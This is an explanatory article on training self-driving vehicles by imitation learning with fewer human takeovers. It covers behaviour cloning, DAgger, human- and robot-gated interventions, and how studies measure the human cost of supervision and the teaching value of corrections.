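# Training self-driving vehicles with fewer human takeovers

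## Why learning vehicles need an expert beside them

A self-driving vehicle follows a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into steering and speed. Engineers can write the policy by hand or train a neural network on examples of good driving, which is called imitation learning. The policy being trained is the learner, and the expert is whoever supplies the correct actions, in the simplest case a human driver. In many training schemes, the expert also watches the learner drive and takes the controls when it errs. Each period of expert driving is called an intervention, or takeover.

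Takeovers demand a lot of a person's attention, so researchers want the same learning and safety from fewer of them. Cutting takeovers risks losing some of both, because researchers first added the expert to make up for a weakness in the most basic kind of imitation learning.

### Copying a driver

In behaviour cloning, the basic kind of imitation learning, an expert drives while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's action at each moment, and a network learns to predict the action from the readings. Researchers applied it to lane keeping as early as the 1980s, according to *HG-DAgger*, a paper by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues on learning from human drivers. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a compact network on about 3.3 hours of simulated driving. Twenty times a second, the network takes in camera images, laser range readings,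 the car's own motion and points marking the lane ahead, and outputs throttle, brake and steering. On recorded moments held out from training, its steering differed from the expert's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

That does not show that the network can drive, even though it sounds close to perfect. When a network labels photographs, a mistake on one has no effect on the next, but a steering mistake changes the next camera image. Suppose the network steers a little too far to the right. The car is now nearer the kerb than the expert ever drove, so the recordings hardly cover the next image, and the network's next action is less reliable. The car may then move even further right. A good expert makes this worse in one respect, because someone who never drifts towards the kerb never demonstrates how to get away from it.

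Distribution shift is the gap between the situations in a learner's training data and those it meets when it drives. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the observation to work by Pomerleau in 1989, and larger networks have not eliminated the problem. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), Zhong, Sicking and colleagues tested SimLingo, a widely used driving network that works from camera images, on simulated routes. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of the routes it failed. The researchers also compared time-to-collision, the number of seconds left before an impact, and found that near-collisions were frequent when the network drove but scarce in its training data.

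### How fast errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the problem. Let a drive last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert visits. Then

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T²ε.

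At each of the T steps, the learner has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case, it never recovers and incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the T chances by ε and by T steps gives T²ε.

A second bound comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It changes where the error is measured: ε now stands for the learner's error in the situations that the learner itself reaches. It also adds a quantity u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the drive if the expert takes over straight afterwards and finishes it. Under those conditions

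cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + uTε.

The better bound depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the expert can repair any slip within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive. But if one slip can ruin the rest of the drive, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

With T = 100 steps, an error rate of 1%, and u = 1, the cloning bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 and the other bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The total cost of a 100-step drive can't exceed 100, so the cloning bound guarantees nothing, and even a learner that fails at every step satisfies it. Kieto's network makes 1,200 decisions a minute, so its error rate would have to be about one in 1.4 million for the cloning bound over one minute to fall to 1.

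The figures of 100 and 1 are worst cases, not forecasts. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor receives its own previous output as its next input. With the same 1% error rate and 100 steps, the formula for that example gives about 29 expected mistakes. The two worst cases also measure ε in different situations, and 99% accuracy is easier to achieve on an expert's route than wherever the learner's own errors lead.

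In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that part of the trouble lies in how people train the clone. If the network trains on the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's actual action a low probability, the performance gap between the clone and a deterministic expert can grow only linearly with T, even without interaction. This requires that the network can represent the expert exactly and that the same policy applies at every step. Under those conditions, interaction cannot improve on linear growth without further assumptions.

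Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for actions that vary smoothly, such as steering angle. Even where disturbances die out quickly by themselves, a smooth and deterministic copy of a smooth and deterministic expert can have an error in use that exceeds its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Remedies include policies that commit to several actions at once and expert data that covers a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reconciles this result with the optimistic analysis by explaining that errors compound less when the learner chooses among discrete actions, and that the optimistic analysis rests on assumptions that poorly fit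 continuous control, which includes driving.

But cloned policies do sometimes drive well. In the author's runs, Kieto's network drove for hours on familiar and new routes without a collision. There was no other traffic, though, and each training recording began with the car slightly off its proper position and heading, which put a few small corrections into the data. On an empty road, a small drift does little harm and leaves time to correct it. That may not be true in traffic, where SimLingo failed. How badly errors compound seems to depend a good deal on how much drift the road conditions allow.

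### Training on the learner's own mistakes

If the trouble is that the recordings lack the situations the learner gets into, the obvious remedy is to go and collect those situations. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. The expert drives, and a first learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner drives. For every situation it reaches, the expert states what the right action would have been, while the car carries out the learner's action.
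3. The new pairs of situation and correct action join all the earlier ones.
4. A new learner trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2. After a set number of rounds, the engineers keep the version that does best on validation.

The expert can optionally share control in the early rounds, when the learner drives so poorly that it gets into situations no later version will encounter. At each step, the car randomly executes either the expert's action or the learner's, and the probability of using the expert's decreases each round.

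Ross and colleagues tried DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off anywhere. A human supplied the correct joystick positions. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger, with one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, produced a learner that almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. A game with a fixed speed and a single track is a mild test, but it shows clearly that the learner improved because DAgger added data from situations the demonstrations lacked.

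*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that DAgger's guarantee assumes some policy can achieve a low error on the states the learner visits, and that it does not ensure good results from limited data.

### From labels to takeovers

Step 2, though harmless in a game, is awkward in a car because the human has to keep giving correct steering commands to a vehicle that does not follow them. Kelly and colleagues explain that people steer by turning the wheel, feeling the car respond and adjusting. If the car never carries out their action, they have no response to adjust to. A driver who turns left and sees nothing happen will tend to turn further, and the computer then stores this exaggerated correction as the right answer. The coin toss does not solve the problem, because when control keeps switching between person and machine, the driver experiences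 something like a delay in the steering and may drive differently to compensate.

The arrangement is also dangerous, since a half-trained network is driving a real car for much of the time. It is laborious too, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies the need for manual labelling as the limit on how far DAgger scales.

Takeovers deal with the first two difficulties. The learner drives until something goes wrong, and then the expert takes full control until he or she hands it back. The expert's recorded actions are real driving, with real feedback, and they begin where the learner's own mistakes have brought the car. Kelly and colleagues built HG-DAgger on this idea. The idea leaves open who should decide when a takeover starts and how long someone has to watch.

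### Who decides, at the traffic cones

A learner is driving a car in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road, and a row of traffic cones closes the lane some way ahead. The learner has seen few cones and holds its course and speed. The car is in a safety-critical state, meaning that a wrong action will soon lead to a collision or take it off the road. What happens next depends on the gate, the rule that decides at each step whether the learner or the expert has control.

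In a human-gated scheme, a person watches the whole drive and decides when to take over. If she sees traffic cones ahead and judges that the learner won't react, she steers into the left lane and hands back control once the car is past. In a robot-gated scheme, she may be doing something else, because the learner's own software estimates at each step whether it needs help and sends a request when it does. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) contrasts human gating, which draws on people's ability to foresee trouble but demands continuous attention, with robot gating, which relieves the person but risks asking for help at the wrong moments. If the software fails to recognise the cones as a problem, it sends no request, and the person may not be watching the road.

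A guardian combines an expert with a gate that checks each of the learner's actions before the car carries it out. The term comes from *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), which compares a guardian to the instructor beside a student driver. In that paper, the gate calculates the probability that the expert would choose the learner's action. If that probability falls below a set threshold, the gate substitutes the expert's action before the learner's mistake can affect the car.

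The car gets past the cones under all of these arrangements, but that is little evidence of what the learner can do, since the expert may have done the difficult part. Measuring the learner's ability requires a test on new roads, with new cones and no expert available.

### Simulated roads and simulated experts

Most of this research is done in simulators, often CARLA or MetaDrive. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of city driving with realistic images, pedestrians, traffic and changeable weather. Researchers can use it to stage events too dangerous to arrange on a street, such as a child running into the road. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator that is less visually realistic but faster and more varied. It generates an unlimited number of road layouts, scatters cones and broken-down cars over them, and runs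 at up to 300 frames per second on an ordinary computer.

The expert is often simulated too. Peng and colleagues assume that a well-performing expert policy is available. Zhong and colleagues use a driving program as the expert. It reads the positions of other road users and the lane geometry directly from the simulator, which neither a human driver nor the learner can do. Kieto's network learned from CARLA's built-in autopilot.

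Using a program as the expert in experiments has advantages. It can supervise millions of steps at little cost, and it behaves the same way each time, so comparisons between methods are cleaner. But unlike a person, a program does not get bored, look away, or need time to reach for the wheel. An experiment with such an expert can show how much a learner gains from a given number of corrections, but not whether a person would have made them in time or how much effort the watching would have taken.

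### Takeovers outside training

People also take over from automated vehicles for reasons other than teaching them. When companies test vehicles on public roads with a test driver on board, a disengagement occurs whenever the driver takes control or the system gives it up. Disengagements may later supply training data, but their first purpose is to keep the test safe. In remote assistance, the vehicle has no driver, and a person elsewhere sends it advice or commands, such as confirmation that it may cross into the other lane to get round traffic cones. A low count of one kind of intervention does not imply a low count of the others. For example, a vehicle could go a year without a disengagement and still need remote assistance every day.

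## What human oversight costs and how it is counted

Researchers who report a lower "human cost" may mean any of five things, and a training method can reduce one of them while raising another:

- steps under expert control
- the number of takeovers, however long each one lasts
- switches of attention, each of which makes a person drop one activity and pick up another
- monitoring time, during which someone has to watch whether or not he or she takes over
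- mental load, meaning how demanding the person finds the work

The training computer logs control and takeovers automatically, which may be why those numbers are so common. Researchers have to decide who counts as watching before they can count monitoring time, and they usually have to ask people about their mental load to measure it.

### Takeovers and time in control

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, give formulas for the two quantities that come straight from the log. They trained household robots, but the same formulas work for a car. Let h be 1 at a step where the human has control and 0 where the learner has it. Over an episode of T steps,

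number of takeovers = h₁ + Σ (1 − hₜ₋₁) hₜ, with the sum running from step 2 to step T

intervention fraction = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / M

Here M is the number of steps in a labelled part of the task. If the labels cover the whole episode, M equals T and the fraction is the intervention rate. The product (1 − hₜ₋₁) hₜ is 1 only if the human has control at step t but not at step t − 1, so the sum counts how many times the human takes over. The sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 contains two takeovers and has an intervention fraction of 3/5. Dividing the number of human-controlled steps by the number of steps per second gives the human's time in control, in seconds.

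Ai and colleagues leave out any takeover shorter than 15 video frames (half a second at 30 frames per second), though its frames still count towards M. This matters little for a household robot, but in a car, a tug at the wheel that short may prevent a collision, and the filter would leave it out.

Over four rounds of correction and retraining on eight tasks, takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the intervention fraction by 69.5% and the time operators spent in control by 72.0%. The remaining takeovers were therefore also shorter, by roughly a quarter. None of these figures includes the time operators spent supervising, which they did throughout, and the paper leaves the measurement of total operator time to future work. In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to interrupt but a script carried out the correction, so "human control" is a loose term there.

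The figures also depend on who is supervising. Three operators with different amounts of experience each taught a robot arm to hang a mug on a rack. After the first round, one had been in control for 34.6% of the time and the other two for about 16%. By the third round, the cumulative shares were 19.9%, 11.8% and 14.7%. A high figure can come from a cautious supervisor as well as from a bad robot, and it's impossible to tell which from the log alone.

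### The price of an interruption

Suppose that in one hour of driving the expert takes over ten times, for 6 seconds each time. In another hour, she takes over sixty times, for 1 second each time. She controls the car for 60 seconds in both hours, so both have an intervention rate of 1.7%. But if she is trying to do other work in between, the second hour is much worse because she is interrupted six times as often.

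Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, a paper on robots that ask for help, put this into a measure of supervisor burden:

B = L × C + D

C is the number of switches between human and robot control, L is the delay each switch causes, and D is the number of actions the expert performs. The unit of time is the duration of one action. Each takeover involves two switches, one at the start and one at the end. The delay covers the time a person needs to interrupt their current task, take the controls and understand the scene well enough to act.

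With a delay of 5 seconds per switch, the ten long takeovers total 5 × 20 + 60 = 160 seconds and the sixty short ones total 5 × 120 + 60 = 660 seconds. Letting go of the wheel may be quicker than taking it. If only the start of a takeover causes a delay, the totals are 110 and 360 seconds, so the short takeovers still take more than three times as long.

The 5 seconds are only an illustration, and the right value depends on what the person is doing. L is large for someone who has to walk across a room to the robot. For someone who already has her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road, L is close to zero, and both hours then have a burden of about 60 seconds. That figure understates her burden, since she could do nothing else for the whole hour. The measure suits robot-gated schemes, where the person has other work to interrupt, but it misses most of the effort in human-gated schemes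 because it doesn't count time spent watching.

Hoque and colleagues also assume that the robot can pause while it waits for the human to take control. A robot arm smoothing fabric can do that, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in 5 seconds. The car therefore has to request a takeover well before the trouble starts, or slow down and stop. On the road, the delay creates a safety problem as well as taking up working time.

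### Fewer but longer takeovers

One way to reduce switching is for the expert to keep control for longer each time. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, tested what this does to the human's total time, using recorded video from wheeled robots on pavements. A navigation model proposed a path, and an automatic judge decided whether a human would have had to take over. The judge called for a takeover if more than 10% of the area the robot would cover overlapped with obstacles, or if a vision-language model found that the path departed from the route the human operator had taken. The researchers then varied how long each takeover lasted. These are the results for MBRA, an existing navigation model:

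| Length of each takeover | Takeovers per minute | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 45 | 15.1% |
| 1 second | 18 | 30.5% |
| 2 seconds | 13 | 41.6% |
| 3 seconds | 10 | 48.1% |

Longer takeovers lower the count because the human is already in control when the robot might otherwise have made an error that triggered another takeover. They also include stretches that the robot could have handled alone. Between the top and bottom rows, takeovers became 15 times longer but less than 5 times rarer, so the human's time in control roughly tripled.

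Whether that is a good trade depends on the delay. With these figures, the formula for supervisor burden gives a lower burden for the 3-second takeovers than for the 0.2-second ones once each switch takes more than about 0.3 seconds. Anyone doing other work will need longer than that to switch, so the longer takeovers would probably be worth it for them. The absolute numbers mean little for ordinary driving, since the researchers chose eventful clips and deliberately gave the models inaccurate target points.

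Ma and colleagues built AURA to save effort in a different way. The human can type an instruction, sketch a path or draw an arrow, and the robot does the steering. With takeovers of 3 seconds, this cut the human's share of the time from 28.0% to between 9.7% and 15.0%, depending on the type of instruction, though interruptions rose from about 6 a minute to about 9. Nobody typed or sketched anything in these runs, so they don't measure how long it takes to compose an instruction. In a small trial on real pavements, human operation took up only 1.73% of the time, but the researchers recorded about 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres.

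A car may also learn less from longer takeovers. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had people train a simulated car with a human-gated method called HACO. When a person intervened rarely and for long stretches, the car later reached its destination in 40% of unassisted tests, compared with 83% when interventions were frequent and short. The 40% comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but still a reason not to choose the length of takeovers purely for the supervisor's convenience.

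### Driving and watching

A normal HACO session lasted about 50 minutes, or 30,000 steps. The human drove for an average of 8,316 steps, just under 28%. That is about 14 minutes of driving and 36 of watching, with hands on the steering wheel throughout. Li and colleagues plot two measures of "human cognitive cost", the share of steps under human control and a penalty for disagreeing with the human. Both fell during training, but the time spent watching did not.

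The comparison between HACO and plain demonstration depends heavily on how human effort is measured. The researchers recorded one hour of expert driving, about 36,000 steps, for their behaviour cloning baseline. In a HACO session, the human drove 77% fewer steps, but the session was only about ten minutes shorter. Most of the apparent reduction in effort came from replacing driving with watching, although the HACO session produced a far better driver than the hour of demonstration did.

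Participants rested for at least three hours after each session, so only two sessions fit in an eight-hour day with the rest included. An employer who counted only the 14 minutes of driving would badly underestimate how many supervisors the work needs.

### Which steps to charge for

When Cai and colleagues tested AIM, their robot-gated method, they tried to measure human-gated and robot-gated schemes on the same scale. They limited every method to 2,000 "expert-involved steps", which they define as the steps that require the expert to monitor. For human-gated methods they count every step of the run, and for robot-gated methods only the steps in which the expert drives. The table gives the resulting counts for two human-gated methods, HG-DAgger and PVP (Proxy Value Propagation), and three robot-gated ones.

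| Method | Who decides | Steps driven by the expert | Steps in the whole run | Steps charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | human | 900 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| PVP | human | 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | learner | 2,000 | 3,600 | 2,000 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | learner | 2,000 | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| AIM | learner | 1,900 | 7,700 | about 2,000 |

AIM appears to require nearly five times as much human effort as PVP when only the steps the expert drove are counted, but the two require the same amount under the charging rule. The rule corrects a distortion, because PVP's expert was also occupied during the 1,600 steps they didn't drive.

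It overcorrects, though, by treating the expert as completely free during the 5,800 steps that AIM's learner drove alone. An expert who must stay near the controls and answer within seconds is limited in what else she can do, although one who can leave the building may be free. If each of those steps counted as even 2% of a step of watching, AIM's total would exceed PVP's 2,000. AIM's learner did finish 82% of its unassisted tests, against 62% for PVP's, so AIM may still be the better use of an expert's time. Comparing how much oversight each method needs to reach the same success rate would be fairer than comparing them on a fixed budget.

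The rule also doesn't count the time the expert needs to regain awareness of the scene. At ten steps a second, the pace of the HACO sessions in the same simulator, AIM's 1,900 steps are 190 seconds of driving. Suppose again that each switch, into or out of the expert's control, takes 5 seconds. If she drives in 10-second stretches, the total is 380 seconds. If she drives for 1 second at a time, it is 2,090 seconds, or 35 minutes. Watching an entire PVP run would take 200 seconds, so the robot-gated method would take more of a person's time than continuous watching.

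The experiment could not measure that delay because its expert was a neural network, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with real people. AIM also still requires some monitoring, since the expert watches the first two drives from beginning to end.

### Workload as people report it

The studies that asked people how hard they found the work mostly involved robot arms. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active operation, in which a person steers the robot, from passive monitoring, and aims to reduce the first. A human demonstrates the task once. A program that can imitate a task from a single example then supplies most of the remaining demonstrations and corrections. The human watches and steps in only when the task is about to fail.

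The intervention rate is the number of human actions divided by all actions in the data, including the initial demonstrations. It was nine to ten times lower than with standard methods, while the success of the trained robots stayed about the same. The participants also filled in the Raw TLX, a questionnaire that averages ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 56.5 to 25.3 on a simulated task with a basketball and a hoop. On the hardest task, in which a real robot arm put a toy duck into a cooker and closed it, the score fell from 81.7 to 38.3.

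Across the four tasks, workload ratings fell by between 52% and 55%, while human actions fell by about 90%. Half the rating does not necessarily mean half the strain, but using the drop in actions to estimate the relief would still have overestimated it considerably. Monitoring probably accounts for some of the remaining workload, although Zhang and colleagues did not have people rate monitoring and operating separately.

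A total score can also hide a trade-off between kinds of effort. In *DexDirect* (2026), people taught a robot by moving its arm with their hands. This is physical work, but they rated its mental demand lower than that of a remote-control method called TeleDex (1.77 versus 3.19), and the overall score was also lower (2.01 versus 3.08). They no longer had to translate their own movements into the robot's. A supervisor who types instructions to a vehicle may instead do less physical work but more mental work.

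*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure the burden of monitoring. Participants operated a robot arm with and without a second task of monitoring for signals, and the researchers calculated the percentage by which monitoring slowed the arm work. The slowdown was smaller with control assisted by eye movements than with manual control, and the Raw TLX score was also lower, at 18.26 against 32.54. The same comparison would work for a robot-gated car. If researchers timed an expert's other work with and without requests from the car, the slowdown would measure the burden of being on call, which Cai and colleagues set at zero.

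## What makes an intervention valuable

A takeover has protective value if it prevents harm at that moment, and teaching value if the recorded correction prevents errors on later drives. It can have a lot of one and little of the other.

An intervention's teaching value can differ from its protective value. If a mattress falls off a lorry in front of the car and the expert swerves round it, she may have saved a life, but the learner will meet so few falling mattresses that the recording will hardly affect its later driving. If the learner steers into a row of foam cones at walking pace on a closed test track, stopping the car has almost no protective value because nobody would have been hurt. But the correction has a lot of teaching value if the learner would make the same mistake at every set of roadworks.

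A takeover can protect the car while teaching it an unwanted habit. Supervisors of HACO, the human-gated method of Li and colleagues, typically rescued the car by slowing down. The trained cars then tended to drive slowly and give way too often at junctions.

Reducing takeovers requires choosing which ones to drop. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. For example, a takeover to swerve around a mattress in the road teaches the vehicle little, but leaving it out would be dangerous.

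### Estimating teaching value

For one kind of situation, a rough formula is

teaching value = chance that the learner errs × cost of the error × number of future visits

The cost is what this one error adds to the drive if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Here is an example with invented figures for 1,000 steps of driving:

| Situation | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Visits | Teaching value |
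|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.2 | 0.01 | 950 | 1.9 |
| Near traffic cones | 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The learner is twice as likely to err on the straight road as near the cones. If its uncertainty matches its error rate, a rule that requests help wherever the learner is least certain will send the expert to the straight road. Eliminating every error there would reduce the total only from 51.9 to 50, while eliminating the errors near the cones would reduce it to 1.9.

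The formula follows from the performance difference lemma, which Foster and colleagues use in their analysis of cloning. Under this lemma, the gap in total cost between the learner and the expert equals a sum over the steps of the learner's own drives. Each step contributes the extra cost of taking the learner's action instead of the expert's, assuming the expert drives from then on. Grouping the steps by situation gives the formula.

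The sum assumes that the expert drives afterwards, when in fact the learner will. It is still correct because it counts the learner's later errors separately, at the steps where they happen. If the learner drifts towards the kerb and then fails to steer back, most of the total comes from the failure to steer back, and the drift adds little because an expert could have corrected it.

The result is an upper limit on what teaching can achieve, because the calculation assumes that corrections remove the error completely. The number of visits also changes as the learner improves, and it should include visits by every car that will use the policy. An event that happens to one car once in its lifetime may happen daily in a large fleet. Counting the whole fleet multiplies the value of every correction by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but correcting a rare error may become worth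 an expert's time.

### Mistakes that the expert can repair

The u in the DAgger bound uTε is called recoverability. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives afterwards. In the example, u is 10, the cost of an error near the cones.

The bound counts every error at that highest value. The learner makes about 190 errors on the straight road and 5 near the cones, so the error rate ε is 0.195 and the bound is 10 × 1,000 × 0.195 = 1,950, about 38 times the true total of 51.9. Because one dangerous kind of situation raises the bound for the entire drive, u can support a guarantee but can't show where the expert should look. Deciding that requires an estimate of how serious errors are in each kind of situation.

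### Corrections or more demonstrations?

An expert who isn't correcting the learner could spend the same time recording more good driving. Foster and colleagues compared the guarantees for the two uses of her time. Let n be the number of drives she demonstrates or labels, R the most that a whole drive can cost, and L the logarithm of the number of policies the learner can choose from. Leaving out constant factors,

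extra cost with DAgger ≤ uTL/n

extra cost with cloning on the logarithmic loss ≤ RL/n

For a drive of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, R is 1,000. If u is again 10, the DAgger bound is 10,000 × L/n and the cloning bound is 1,000 × L/n, so the guarantee for plain demonstrations is ten times tighter.

This seems to contradict the case for takeovers. The argument behind it relies on counting drives in which the learner disagrees with the expert at least once, however many steps they disagree on. Learner and expert drive identically until their first disagreement, so the share of drives with a disagreement is the same whichever of them is at the wheel, and recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. A drive with a disagreement is at most R worse than the expert's, with no extra factor for the length of the drive. Foster and colleagues also constructed a small problem, with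 u equal to 1, in which no method, interactive or not, can do better than a constant times T/n.

The comparison assumes a deterministic expert whom a single policy can represent exactly, and it measures expert help by the number of drives. It is doubtful that a policy can represent a human driver exactly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), replying directly to Foster and colleagues in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, name driving as a field where a human demonstrator may sense more than the learner does. If she brakes for something the cameras missed, the learner can't copy her rule from any number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the error from such a mismatch can again grow with the length of the drive.

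They also give examples, which they call somewhat contrived, in which interaction helps even on very short tasks. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but her second can repair any first action. A clone has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair. In another, the expert reveals which action is right and how much worse each alternative would be. That difference is the cost term in the formula for teaching value. Knowing it can reduce the number of drives needed by an arbitrarily large factor, but only if the expert reveals it in situations that the learner reaches.

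### Paying by the label

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, got a result more favourable to interaction by counting labelled steps instead of drives. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the learner drives, the computer picks one step at random, and the expert gives the right action for that step alone. The learner updates immediately and drives again. After N labels, the learner's extra cost is at most about uTL/N.

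Suppose that one such label takes the expert as much effort as C steps of ordinary demonstration. With the effort needed for N labels, the expert could instead demonstrate CN/T drives, which gives cloning a bound of RTL/(CN). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u. With the figures used above, R/u is 100, so interaction has the better guarantee as long as a label takes much less effort than 100 recorded steps. If a single mistake can ruin the whole drive, u equals R and the advantage disappears.

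In four simulated walking and running tasks, STAGGER often needed significantly fewer labels than cloning, and on several it matched or beat cloning with half as many. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The theory assumes discrete actions and an expert policy the learner can represent exactly, so it doesn't strictly apply to these experiments or to steering.

Li and Zhang also assume that letting the learner drive takes no human effort. That is nearly true in a simulator. On a road, collecting one label from each of 1,000 separate drives would require someone to watch every drive. If watching 1,000 steps yields one label, C is around 1,000 and demonstrations are again the better choice. A takeover falls between these cases because it yields a run of labels at once. Li and Zhang note that a short corrective segment may take less effort than labelling its steps one by one, but they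 leave measuring that effort to future work.

They also show that combining demonstrations and corrections can beat either alone. In one example, a learner travels along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong step is fatal. The path sometimes leads onto a safe slope, where a wrong step only takes the learner to a rest area, from which it must find its way back. The expert never strays into the rest area, so her demonstrations don't show the way out. A learner trained only by interaction keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned much else. The combined method learns to follow the edge safely from demonstrations and needs only a few answers from the expert at the rest area.

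In a simulation of the cliff with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, starting with 800 recorded steps was enough to make the combined method much more efficient than cloning or STAGGER. With only 200 recorded steps, it still had to explore the edge first. For driving, this suggests using demonstrations for situations where the car can't recover from a mistake and corrections for situations where it can. A supervised car has an advantage over the simulated learner because a human can take the wheel before a crash.

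### Experts who make mistakes

The case for interaction is much stronger when the expert is unreliable. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) models an expert whose answers are partly random. The expert's margin in a situation is the probability of her most likely action minus that of the next most likely. If she would brake with probability 0.7 and swerve with probability 0.2, the margin is 0.5. Sekhari and colleagues constructed a problem in which the expert's margin is never small, yet any method that learns only from recordings needs on the order of 2^T demonstrations for a task of T steps, or about a billion for 30 steps.

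Their own algorithm asks questions selectively. At each step, it compares the learner's preferred action with the runner-up and checks whether any model that still fits the expert's earlier answers could reverse the order. If so, the learner asks. The bound on the number of questions has three main ingredients:

- how often the ideal driver would pass through situations where the expert's margin is small
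- the size of the margin elsewhere, with half the margin meaning roughly four times the questions
- the eluder dimension, a measure of how long new situations can keep turning up in which the earlier answers don't settle what to do

On a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm matched methods that don't choose their questions, with significantly fewer queries.

Earlier analyses required an expert who is confident in every situation the learner might reach. Sekhari and colleagues require confidence only in situations the ideal driver would reach, and they use driving to explain why. People know what to do in familiar traffic but may be unsure in an emergency they have rarely faced. This uncertainty also limits what a vehicle can learn from a last-second takeover, because a panicked swerve is a poor example to copy.

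The rule for asking doesn't account for how serious an error would be. In the example with the cones, it would keep asking about the straight road as long as the right action there was uncertain, even if the answer made little difference. Later gating rules try to account for risk as well as uncertainty.

In Sriraman and colleagues' model of the noise, the expert acts correctly at each step with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action from some noise distribution. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η) raised to roughly the power T, where T is the number of steps. At 20 decisions a second, a minute of driving has 1,200 steps. If one action in a hundred is a random slip, only about one minute in 170,000 contains no slip, and cloning needs about 170,000 times as many demonstrations. With interaction, the number of drives needed grows at most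 with the square of T.

Unlike these slips, real drivers' errors last for many steps, and drivers usually notice and correct them, so the figure of 170,000 is not an estimate for human drivers. The paper's experiments used sums and school mathematics problems. Interactive training clearly beat cloning when the teacher was noisy, but did only about as well when the teacher was clean.

### Continuous steering

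The guarantee that favours cloning also applies poorly to steering, because a predicted steering angle almost never exactly matches the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable, so that small deviations grow by themselves, no method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can avoid errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. A car reversing with a trailer is one such system.

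Small deviations and the expert's responses to them can also be recorded without takeovers. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* shows that it can be enough to add random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations. The proof requires the system to be stable under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. The paper treats this stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. If the effect shrinks to 90% of its previous size at each step, the effects of one push over the rest of the drive add up to at most ten times the initial effect.

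On a simulated running figure, noisy demonstrations did about as well as more advanced iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, methods such as DAgger could do worse, partly because the half-trained learner moved so badly that the situations it got into were of little use. Adding noise to the steering while someone drives is easy in a simulator, but on a public road it creates the risk that a supervisor is there to prevent.

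### Are fewer takeovers better?

In practice, the source of the labels seems to matter more than their number. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested this on a robot that retrieves objects from a pile. The robot succeeded in 66.7% of attempts when trained on 26,373 labels from expert demonstrations, and in 87.8% when trained on the same number of labels from situations the learner had reached. With more than four times as many demonstration labels, it succeeded in only 78.8%.

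The same experiment shows how quickly further corrections can stop helping much. The first round added about 31,000 labels and improved performance by 20.4 percentage points. The next two rounds added about 27,000 labels each, but their gains of 2.0 and 1.7 points are too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

The main evidence that fewer interventions aren't always better in driving comes from HACO's ablation, a comparison in which researchers change one part of a method. When takeovers were rare and long, the success rate in unassisted tests fell from 83% to 39.7%, and the average test score fell from 349 to 220. Safety violations hardly changed, going from 0.79 to 0.87 per drive, so the car mainly got worse at reaching its destination.

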